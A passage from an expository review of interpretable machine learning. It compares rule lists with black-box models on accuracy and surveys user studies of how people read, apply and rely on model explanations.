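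In *Interpretable Machine Learning Classifiers for Brain Tumour Survival Prediction*, Charlton, Poon and colleagues (2021) compared methods that others had developed. They used the records of 1,018 British patients to predict who would survive more than a year after diagnosis. BRL had an AUC of 0.759 and falling rule lists 0.784, while logistic regression, random forests and a support vector machine scored between 0.804 and 0.808. BRL predicted correctly for 76% of patients and the support vector machine for 81%.

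Charlton and colleagues are too generous in calling this loss minimal, since five more wrong predictions in every hundred patients could matter a good deal. They call it minimal partly because it is small compared with how much the scores varied between rounds of testing. But if every method faced the same test groups, some of that variation would come from groups that were harder for all of them, and it wouldn't make a consistent difference between methods less real.

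The result doesn't show that shorter lists are always less accurate, though. In the printed examples, the falling list has five rules before the "else" and the BRL list has eleven, yet falling lists did better overall. The coarse ranges for age and tumour size can't explain why the black boxes were more accurate, because those models received the same ranges. The black boxes might have done even better with exact values.

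### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin, who helped create BRL, argues in her 2018 paper on black boxes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. Her claim is about structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of prior offences. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data once somebody has prepared the features properly. Readability may even improve accuracy, because people who can see what a model is doing can find and correct mistakes in the data.

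One of her reasons for expecting accurate readable models to exist is the Rashomon set, the collection of models that are almost as good as the best one:

```
Rashomon set  =  all models f in a chosen class with
                 error(f)  ≤  lowest error in the class + ε
```

Here ε (epsilon) is the loss of accuracy that the user will tolerate. The name "Rashomon set" goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who borrowed it from the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin reasons that a large and varied set probably contains at least one model that people can read.

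This is most plausible when chance strongly influences the outcome. Insurance records cannot be used to predict exactly who will have a stroke next year, so even the best model makes many errors, and many different models may be nearly as accurate.

The argument is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one. A Rashomon set could contain thousands of models, all of them complicated. Whether it contains a readable one also depends on ε and on which models are in the class. If we take 1 − AUC as the error in the stroke study, BRL-post has an error of 0.225 and BRL-point, the readable list, has an error of 0.244. The readable list is therefore in the Rashomon set if ε is 0.02, but not if ε is 0.01. Adding a more accurate kind of model to the class would lower the threshold, and some readable models might drop out of the set.

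Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations is strongest when a readable model is nearly as accurate as the black box. A doctor who used the black box would then risk being misled by an unfaithful explanation for almost no gain in accuracy. Charlton and colleagues, who applied the popular explanation methods LIME and SHAP to their black boxes, also warn that such methods may explain individual predictions unreliably. But if the black box is much more accurate, the hospital has to weigh the risk of misleading explanations against the wrong predictions the black box would avoid.

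### Images, text and the work of building features

Rudin's argument about structured data doesn't carry over easily to images and text. The Trondheim model that predicted cerebral palsy used videos of infants, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Before BRL could use the videos, someone would have to turn them into conditions such as "clenched fist". A neural network would probably have to detect the fist, so the readable rules would depend on a black box. Neural networks generally predict best in fields where data are plentiful, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

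Even structured data takes work to prepare. Charlton and colleagues started with 1,296 patients and 225 variables. They removed incomplete records, filled in missing values, sorted 37 types of symptom into six groups and combined overlapping variables, such as tumour type and grade. They also compared three ways of dividing numbers into ranges. They ended up with 19 features.

Much of this work would help any model, and clinicians may learn something from doing it. It is also expensive, and a hospital that wants predictions for twenty conditions might have to do it twenty times. Rudin accepts that readable models can take considerable effort to build but thinks it is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

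A newer kind of black box, the tabular foundation model, needs much less of it. This is a neural network that its developers have already trained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table, it uses the rows with known outcomes as examples and predicts the outcomes for the other rows without further training.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

These models have changed how methods compare on structured data. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that compares methods on 51 data sets and gives each method an Elo rating, as in chess. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points, and a method with a 400-point lead over another should win on ten data sets for every one it loses (*TabPFN-3*, 2026).

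In the 2025 results, the leader was a combination of carefully tuned neural networks with 1,569 points. LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees that correct one another's errors, was close behind with 1,532 in its best version. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the leaderboard from October 2026, when it had 99 entries. These are five of them:

| Method | Type | Elo | Average room for improvement |
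|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM, tuned | boosted trees | 1,368 | 18% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | readable additive model | 1,220 | 21% |
| Random forest, tuned | many trees | 1,138 | 23% |
| Linear model, tuned | weighted sum | 949 | 35% |

The last column shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best method for each data set was. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that by November another foundation model, a version of LimiX-2, led with 1,998 points.

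An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, learns a curve for each feature that shows how its value raises or lowers the prediction, then adds up their contributions. It can also include terms for some pairs of features. A doctor can inspect every curve, but working out a prediction would take her longer than with a short rule list. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* notes that additive models remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features.

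The ratings support Rudin's claim fairly well against the older black boxes, but not against the best foundation models. The EBM ranks above random forests, which were among the best methods in the stroke study. LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 70% of data sets, but the average room for improvement is similar for the two. Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model, should beat the EBM on about 99% of data sets.

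An Elo rating counts wins regardless of their size, so the size of the errors matters too. For a model with an AUC of 0.80, a 21% lower error would mean an AUC of about 0.84. That would be a larger gain than random forests had over BRL-point in the stroke study. But the 21% is an average over very different data sets, and the difference on a hospital's own data could be much larger or close to zero.

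*XNNTab* (2025) compares readable and black-box models on seven data sets, using an F1 score that gives each class equal weight. XGBoost, another method based on boosted trees, beat a single decision tree by between 0.015 and 0.19. If the user could pick the better of the tree and logistic regression for each data set, XGBoost's lead would be below 0.05 on five of them and about 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two.

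Billa and colleagues tested seven readable models on 79 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. The EBM had a slight advantage, but most of the others, including logistic regression and small decision trees, performed about equally well overall, and their ranking varied from one data set to the next. Measures such as the number of cases or the balance between the two outcomes didn't reliably predict which model would do best, so it is practical to try several.

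None of the 99 entries in the October leaderboard is a rule list, and Billa and colleagues didn't test one either. The most direct evidence on rule lists therefore still comes from the older comparisons, in which BRL's AUC was about 0.02 to 0.06 below the best on the medical, bail and school data. The best black boxes have since improved, so the gap may well be larger today. We can't tell from these benchmarks how much a foundation model would gain on the stroke records, where chance may limit every method.

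### From accurate predictions to accurate decisions

All of these tests measure the accuracy of the model's own predictions, but a person who decides with the model's help can reject them. In the brain tumour study, BRL's predictions were correct for roughly 76 patients in 100, and the support vector machine's for about 81. Suppose a doctor who can read the list notices eight of BRL's 24 errors and wrongly rejects one of its correct predictions. She would be right for 83 patients, two more than a colleague who accepted every prediction from the support vector machine.

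If reading the list made her overconfident, she might reject six correct predictions instead of one. She would then be right about only 78 patients, fewer than with the black box. To find out which case is more realistic, researchers have to give people the models and record what they decide.

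## How the quality of an explanation is measured

Experiments that record people's decisions are slow and expensive, especially when the people are doctors or judges, so researchers often measure something easier. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that the field largely relied on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". They distinguished three levels of evaluation:

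- **Functionally grounded** evaluation involves no people. The researcher scores the explanation with a formula, for example by counting rules.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output.
- **Application-grounded** evaluation observes people doing the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients.

The simpler levels of evaluation are informative only if their results carry over to real decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim advise researchers to match the test to the claim, so anyone who claims that a method helps doctors should test it on the task those doctors do or a closely related one. Such tests remain rare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people judge when to follow AI advice, and 20 of them used laypeople.

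An invented loan case shows how an explanation can do well on most measures and still lead to a bad decision. A bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, and the explanation is "She missed a payment in March." The loan officer finds this clear and convincing, and refuses a loan that the applicant would have repaid. The model doesn't use a note in her file, which records that the bank's own payment system failed on the day the payment was due and that she paid the next morning.

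### Fidelity and length

An explanation that attributes a prediction to a missed payment has high fidelity if the missed payment did drive the prediction. When the explanation is a simpler model, researchers can measure fidelity as the share of cases in which the two models agree. Feature attributions are harder to check, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. Researchers commonly test an attribution method on a model that people can already read, such as logistic regression, to see whether the attributions match how that model works. A method that passes this test may still fail on a neural network.

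Even a perfect score for fidelity wouldn't show whether the model is right about the applicant, which is what the officer needed to know.

Length is even easier to measure, by counting rules or conditions. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such counts once experiments have shown that people find the shorter models easier to understand. But explanations of equal length can differ in difficulty, because experts group details and treat each group as one idea. Experts may even prefer a longer model that confirms facts they know. In the loan case, adding "the model does not use the notes in her file" would have lengthened the explanation, but it might have led the officer to read the note.

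### Simulatability, satisfaction and mental models

To test simulatability, a researcher shows people an explanation and a new case, and asks them what the model will predict. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest asking what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The loan officer would probably answer both questions well, since a missed payment leads to a prediction of default. But people can answer both correctly without considering whether the model's prediction is correct.

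Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues developed measures for DARPA's explainable AI programme in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. On their questionnaire, users rate whether an explanation has enough detail, seems complete and lets them judge when to trust the system. In a trial with eight volunteers, explanations that experts had written to be good scored 43 on average, and deliberately bad ones scored 30. The scale can apparently detect sparse or partly false explanations, although the sample was very small. The loan officer might mistakenly give the explanation high marks even for showing when to trust the model.

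Hoffman and colleagues recommend testing users' mental models (their understanding of how the system works) because people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. A researcher can ask users to predict an output and justify their answer, draw a diagram of the system, or find errors planted in an explanation.

They advise using more than one of these methods because different methods can give different results. In one study they cite, people who drew adequate diagrams did not make better predictions. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or incorrect understanding of it. The results of mental-model tests also depend on the questions asked. The loan officer's error would show up only if someone asked what information the model leaves out.

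### DARPA's chain and its four conditions

The DARPA programme connected these measures in a chain:

```
explanation  →  user's mental model  →  task performance
                                     →  appropriate trust
```

A good explanation should improve the user's mental model, which should help the user perform well and trust the system to the right degree. Hoffman and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that experiments have to test.

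The trials with and without explanations that Gunning and Aha planned are two of the programme's four experimental conditions. In the third, users get only partial explanations, and in the fourth, they work with a state-of-the-art system that can't produce explanations.

The last condition matters because an explainable system may predict less well than a black box. Suppose loan officers make 78% of decisions correctly with a system's explanations, 75% with the same system but no explanations, and 80% with the best black box. The explanations help, but the bank would still get more correct decisions if its officers used the black box.

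### Reliance as two numbers

Appropriate reliance has two parts, which researchers can measure separately:

```
right advice accepted  =  right predictions the person follows   ÷  all right predictions
wrong advice rejected  =  wrong predictions the person overrides ÷  all wrong predictions
```

Ideally both are 100%. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. When there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong prediction produces the right one, so the person's accuracy is

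```
accuracy  =  p × (right advice accepted) + (1 − p) × (wrong advice rejected)
```

where p is the accuracy of the model. The next example has invented figures for two groups of loan officers who each assess the same 100 applications. The model is right about 80 of them.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (out of 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Right advice accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
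| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 74 |

The explanation raises the officers' trust in the model but leaves their accuracy unchanged, because they overrule eight fewer correct predictions and accept eight more wrong ones. If most of the model's errors are approvals of bad loans, the bank may lose money. Both groups do worse than the model alone.

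Accuracy can rise even when people get no better at spotting errors. If an explanation made officers ten percentage points more likely to accept any advice, they would make eight more correct decisions on the 80 right predictions and two fewer on the 20 wrong ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the advice more, whether or not it was correct. People also followed the advice more when they could see that the model's assessments of the photos and of the technical details agreed, although in this experiment agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right.

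Counting accepted advice has another weakness. An officer who had already decided to refuse a loan will appear to accept the model's advice to refuse it. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that this design makes possible:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the person starts out wrong and the advice is right. It is the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
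- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the person starts out right and the advice is wrong. It is the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

Ten of the 22 studies define appropriate reliance in this way, and another ten use the simpler approach based on final decisions. Two studies that report on "appropriate reliance" may therefore have measured different things.

Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for either approach. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more tended to follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

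### A test of the shortcuts

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether simplified tasks and ratings predict how well people decide. They showed people 24 photos of meals, along with the output of a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. For half the meals, the explanation was four photos of meals the AI considered similar. For the other half, it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. A careful reader could catch some errors, for example when the list included bacon but the photo showed beets.

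In the simplified task, 183 people saw the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. Their predictions were right 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation. They trusted the AI slightly more when it showed photos (3.55 out of 5, against 3.40 for lists), and 62% said they would rather use the version with photos.

In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no help. The results for the two kinds of explanation were:

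| | Ingredient lists | Similar photos |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (out of 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Share of people who preferred this version | 63% | 37% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

This time people trusted and preferred the lists, but they overrode more of the AI's errors when they saw photos. A designer who followed their preferences would have chosen the explanation that led to more overreliance. In the simplified task, people happened to prefer the photos, but their accuracy scores did not indicate that photos would help people catch errors.

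The ratings did reflect the benefit of having an explanation. People trusted the AI more and found it more helpful when it gave explanations, and they also made better decisions. They answered 74% of questions correctly with explanations, 68% with recommendations alone and 46% without any help. But the ratings did not show which kind of explanation was better. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI alone, which answered 75% correctly.

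The groups were small and the task was unlike a doctor's or a judge's work. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. The experiments are good evidence that the shortcuts can mislead, but they don't show how often.

The researchers think the difference arose because people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer but can skip it when making a real decision. When 11 people thought aloud during the real task, most preferred the photos, as in the simplified task. The researchers suspect that talking made these people pay more attention.

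Asking people for a decision before showing them the advice may have a similar effect. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to decide first. Studies with this design may therefore find better reliance than there would be in a hospital where doctors see the prediction straight away.

### How much an explanation could add

When an experiment finds no benefit, the explanation may have been poor, people may have used it badly, or there may have been little room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes a way to distinguish these causes. The researcher first specifies the possible outcomes, the available decisions and how good each decision is for each outcome. The researcher then calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would do who knows exactly how the information relates to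 the outcomes and always uses it to choose the best option.

Suppose 20 of 100 loan applicants would default, and the score is the percentage of correct decisions. Without looking at any files, the ideal decision-maker would approve everyone and score 80. This is the baseline. With the full files, the ideal decision-maker would score, say, 90. This is the benchmark, which no real officer with the same information can be expected to beat. Suppose that real officers score 82 when they see the files and the model's predictions, and 84 when they also see explanations. Guo and colleagues define three values:

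```
theoretic value            =  benchmark − baseline            =  90 − 80  =  10
human-complementary value  =  benchmark − score attainable
                              from people's own decisions     =  90 − 82  =   8
behavioural value          =  score with explanation
                              − score without it              =  84 − 82  =   2
```

For the human-complementary value, the ideal decision-maker sees only what the officers decided without explanations. Its best option here is to copy them, which scores 82. The explanation added two of the eight points still available. If the officers had scored 89, even a perfect explanation could have added only one point.

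Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker, because it is calculated from the case's features and the model's prediction, and an ideal decision-maker already draws every useful conclusion from these. Real people miss things, so an explanation can help them by conveying information about the outcome that they did not have or had not used, or by leading them to make better use of what is in front of them. The loan officer could already see the missed payment in the file, so the remark about it did neither. On this view, fidelity is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be useful.

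The framework was applied to two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 points.

But highlighting random words also raised it by 7 points. Random highlighting gives no information about whether a review is fake, so much of the benefit of the real highlighting may have come from something else, such as closer reading.

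In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Almost none of the explanations contained useful information that wasn't already reflected in people's own decisions, and the effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this result, but they already knew it, so predicting the result of a new experiment would be a stronger test.

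The benchmark is also only an estimate. Every review is different, so treating each one separately would make the ideal decision-maker look perfect. The researchers therefore group similar reviews, which may hide details that a person could use. Still, the framework suggests that a bank or hospital could start cheaply by having some staff make decisions without explanations, finding out what information they miss, and choosing an explanation that supplies it.

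## Experiments on whether people can read and apply rules

People can misread a rule list even though all its rules are visible. When Lakkaraju and colleagues asked students to describe part of a Bayesian rule list in words, most of the descriptions were wrong.

The 47 students came from a data mining course at Stanford. Each saw one of two models learned from the same patient records, which covered six diseases. One model was a rule list from BRL, and the other was a decision set, an unordered kind of model that Lakkaraju and colleagues had developed. Both had about a dozen rules.

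Ten of the 12 questions were true-or-false and gave only a few facts about a patient. For example, participants had to say whether they could be absolutely sure that a smoker with a respiratory illness has lung cancer. For the other two, they had to write a short paragraph describing the patients who, according to the model, have a particular disease.

| | Decision set | Bayesian rule list |
|---|---|---|
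| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

If about half the students saw the list, they wrote fewer than 50 descriptions of it and got only about eight right. The 397-second figure is therefore rough, but the gap between 81% and 17% is far too large to be due to chance.

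### Why a list is hard to describe

The most common mistake with the list was to forget that a rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. The paper prints a short example, which in simplified wording runs:

```
IF       respiratory illness, smoker, age 50+   THEN  lung cancer
ELSE IF  at risk of depression                  THEN  depression
ELSE IF  high body mass index, age 60+          THEN  diabetes
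ELSE IF  headaches and dizziness                THEN  depression
ELSE IF  many visits to the doctor              THEN  diabetes
ELSE IF  tired disposition                      THEN  depression
ELSE                                                  diabetes
```

It is tempting to say that the depression patients are those who are at risk of depression, have headaches and dizziness, or tend to be tired. But the list predicts diabetes for a heavy 65-year-old whose only other complaints are headaches and dizziness. A correct description needs more exceptions at each step:

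- people at risk of depression, except smokers of 50 or over with a respiratory illness
- people with headaches and dizziness, except those smokers and anyone of 60 or over with a high body mass index
- people with a tired disposition, except both of those groups and anyone who often visits the doctor.

Some students mentioned other diseases instead, writing for instance that a patient without lung cancer is likely to have depression. Others explained only one of several rules for the disease, a mistake that readers of the decision set also made.

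*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) points to a mathematical reason for the difficulty. Suppose a doctor wants to find a set of facts about a patient that guarantees the list's prediction, whatever the other facts are, and contains nothing unnecessary. For decision lists this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every long list. People can solve it for a list of four lines, but not in general. The true-or-false questions were a milder version of the same problem, since they asked whether certain facts were enough.

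The result is not conclusive evidence against rule lists. Lakkaraju and colleagues were testing their own method. Their students already understood if-then-else statements, so people without that training might do worse with either model. The marking also seems to have favoured decision sets, because a student could describe a disease correctly by giving its rules one after another, even though tie-breaks and defaults decide some of the predictions.

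Most importantly, no question asked the students to classify a patient from a complete description. A list should do well at that task because the reader can stop at the first rule that applies, whereas the reader of a decision set has to check every rule in case two of them conflict. The 17% figure is good evidence that an auditor would struggle to say which patients a list classes as high-risk, but weak evidence that a doctor would struggle to find the rule that applies to one patient.

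### Applying a model to a case

In *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, Wang (2017) asked students to classify cases. The paper proposes rules whose conditions can contain several values, such as "lives in California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon, and is married or divorced". This rule replaces eight ordinary ones.

The participants were 66 undergraduates in a machine learning class who had passed a screening question about rules. Each saw five models for predicting credit card default, all built by different methods, and used every model to classify two cases. The students were most accurate with multi-value rule sets and Bayesian rule sets, and least accurate with the lists from the fast version of BRL. But they worked through those lists faster than through the models from two older methods, CBA and Ripper.

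Length doesn't explain BRL's poor result, since its lists averaged 15 conditions, compared with 17 for Bayesian rule sets, 23 for Ripper and 35 for CBA. Wang suspects that the "else if" structure confused the students, and says that the other four methods produce unordered rules. But Lakkaraju and colleagues treat CBA as a method for ordered lists, and students did better with CBA than with BRL. Wang had also helped develop the two methods that did best. This is some evidence that people make more mistakes with lists even when classifying single cases, but it comes from one small study with two cases per model.

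How well people can describe a model does not reliably show whether they can apply it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people tried to work out an AI's decision rule using explanations. When the explanations were fully correct, 23 participants could predict at least 80% of the AI's decisions, but only 12 of them could state its rule. Nine stated a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. When the explanations were partly incorrect, 17 people stated the rule correctly, but nine of them predicted fewer than 80% of the decisions. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because very short answers are hard to mark. These participants also had to infer the rule, whereas people using a rule list can read it directly.

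A decision table also avoids hidden conditions, by listing combinations of conditions with the result for each. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared tables with decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, in which a single condition combines several features in a weighted sum. On credit-scoring problems, people answered more accurately, more quickly and with more confidence when using tables than when using any of the other formats.

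Tables grow quickly as conditions are added. The BRL stroke list has only seven lines, but it uses five medical conditions and three age groups, so a table with every combination would need 96 rows. Merging rows with the same result would shorten the table, but it would probably still be longer than the list. A table is sensible when there are only three or four conditions. For a single patient and a longer model, a list may still be easier. A hospital could reduce the main risk of error by having software highlight the line that applies and show which earlier rules the patient did not meet.

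### What slows readers down

Many methods for learning rules penalise length, on the assumption that people find short models easier. Researchers at Harvard and Google tested this assumption in two large studies, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The researchers wrote rule sets by hand about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

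Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people through Mechanical Turk and asked them to check whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 and added two tasks. In one, a test of simulatability, people chose a recommendation themselves. In the other, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a given recommendation was right.

The researchers analysed only people who had passed a set of practice questions, 452 in the earlier study and 367 in the later one. The table shows how much time each kind of complexity added to a correct answer, with ranges covering the food and medical versions.

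| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 seconds | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more term in the "then" part | 1.3–1.7 seconds | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | 4.6–8.4 seconds | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
| Giving the concepts names | 12–15 seconds | 8–13 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 2.1–2.4 seconds | 0.9–1.9 seconds (not significant) |

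An intermediate concept is a combination of facts that several rules use. One rule set defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then used "windy" in later rules. The researchers expected such names to save time, but people were faster when the rules repeated the full definition. This may be partly because the named versions were longer. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a fuller report on the later study, that the named concepts were added to the four ordinary lines. But at about one second per line, one to five extra lines account for only a few of the 8–13 seconds.

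Intermediate concepts may still be useful when people already know them. A doctor knows what "immunosuppressed" means, so she may apply a rule that uses the word faster than one that lists the causes. "Windy", by contrast, was an arbitrary label that people had to look up.

The effects on accuracy were much smaller. In the earlier study, each extra line lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the drop was statistically clear only in the medical version. In the later study, no kind of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. In both studies, the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. The results therefore probably understate how many errors long rule sets would cause among untrained or hurried readers.

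People who could follow the rules took between 8 and 30 seconds longer with ten lines than with two. That delay hardly matters to a doctor deciding whether a patient should take an anticoagulant for years, but it might in intensive care. These results may not hold for rule sets of 30 or 40 lines, since neither study went beyond ten. People also seem to have more trouble with other kinds of model as the models get larger. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver and colleagues, 2016) found a clear relationship between size and difficulty for decision trees, and Lage and colleagues cite a house-price experiment in which people found longer models harder to simulate.

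The type of question affected accuracy more than the length of the rules did. In Lage and colleagues' experiment on length, people's odds of correctly answering a question about a changed fact were about a quarter (medical version) or a fifth (food version) of their odds of correctly predicting the recommendation. If 95% of predictions were right, for example, a quarter of the odds would mean about 83% of answers about changes were right. A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what she could change, which is the harder kind of question. Even a bank with a readable model would do better to work out the answer for her than to send her the rules.

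### People don't always prefer short rules

A rule can be easy to apply but unconvincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) call a rule plausible if people are likely to accept it as an explanation. In five experiments, they collected 2,958 judgements from 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada.

In the experiment on length, people saw pairs of rules that were roughly equally accurate and covered similar numbers of cases. In one pair, both rules predicted that a mushroom is edible, the short one from its smell alone and the long one from four conditions about its gills, stalk, ring and spores. For mushrooms, people tended to find the longer rule more plausible. The correlation between length and preference, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for the quality of life in cities,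 and close to zero for films and traffic accidents.

Some of this preference came from people misreading the word "and". Each condition added to a rule with "and" narrows the set of cases it covers. In everyday English, "and" can widen a group, as in "he invited friends and colleagues", which includes people who are only one or the other. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with test questions that screened out people who misunderstood this. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms.

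The screening also suggests that many laypeople can't reliably read even a single rule. Among those who tried the mushroom task, the share who failed the initial quiz rose from 13% to 44% once it included these questions. Some who failed may have been rushing to get paid, but a bank that sends rules to its customers should expect many of them to misunderstand rules that join conditions with "and".

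Familiarity with the subject also seems to matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study in which 100 students found larger models of employment conditions, which they knew something about, easier to understand, but preferred smaller models about contact lenses. In another study, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred an explanation that gave a weight to every feature.

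BRL's prior pushes in the other direction. Suppose two antecedents cover exactly the same patients, one with a single condition and the other with two. The data cannot distinguish them, so the prior decides. If the pool contains 200 single conditions and 2,000 pairs, and η is 1 as in the stroke study, the prior probabilities are

```
one condition   =  2/3 × 1/200    =  1/300
two conditions  =  1/3 × 1/2,000  =  1/6,000
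```

BRL therefore considers the shorter rule 20 times as probable, even if every doctor finds the longer one more convincing.

This is still a reasonable way to learn a list. The prior guards against chance patterns, and shorter lists take less time to read. But it would be wrong to justify the prior by claiming that people are more willing to accept short rules. If doctors find a rule too bare, the hospital could keep it and display other features common among the patients it covers. Medical experts in a study that Fürnkranz and colleagues cite found rules more plausible with such additions. But the additions could also make wrong predictions more convincing.

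*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four ways of presenting models for loans and online fraud, ranging from a short equation to simplified rules and points. With every format, 92% to 100% of answers about the effect of a given condition were correct. These high scores are consistent with the Stanford result, because saying what one condition does is much easier than describing everyone with a disease. One format may not suit everyone. People in finance and risk management chose a rule showing the direction of each effect in 57% of their assessments and points in 29%, while AI researchers chose points in 72% and the directional rule in 18%.

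### Reading a prediction and judging it

None of these tests measured whether people could tell when a model was wrong. Lage and colleagues wrote their tasks about aliens so that participants couldn't use outside knowledge. This isolates how well people read the rules, but a doctor needs outside knowledge to recognise a bad prediction.

Readers also need to notice how much evidence supports a rule, and many may not. In another of their experiments, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of rules and told them how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule covered 995 films and was right for 52% of them, while a more specific one covered 55 and was right for 53%. People tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage, but the number of films made no clear difference. BRL's credible intervals also reflect how much evidence supports a rule, but a doctor who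 reads "80% (52–97%)" may remember only the 80%.

The pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying is an extreme case. Its rule has one condition that anyone can apply, so a doctor could correctly predict the model's output for a patient with asthma and still make the mistake of sending that patient home.

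## Controlled experiments: do explanations improve decisions?

Experiments can test whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they see explanations of its predictions. In the standard design, researchers randomly assign people to decide alone, with the model's predictions, or with the same predictions plus explanations. Only the comparison between the last two groups isolates the effect of the explanations, because nothing else differs between them.

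It also helps to know how well the model would do alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight earlier experiments and found that the model alone outperformed the people it was helping in every one. In one, on fake hotel reviews, people got 51% right without help and 75% with it, but the model got 87%. When the model is that far ahead, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by making them follow the model's advice more often.

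### A house-price model with its workings on show

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested interpretable models rather than post-hoc explanations. In four experiments, 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model, a weighted sum of each apartment's features.

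The researchers varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether people saw its weights or only its output. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all the ordinary apartments. Any difference between the groups on these apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

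The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, each person assessed 12 more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

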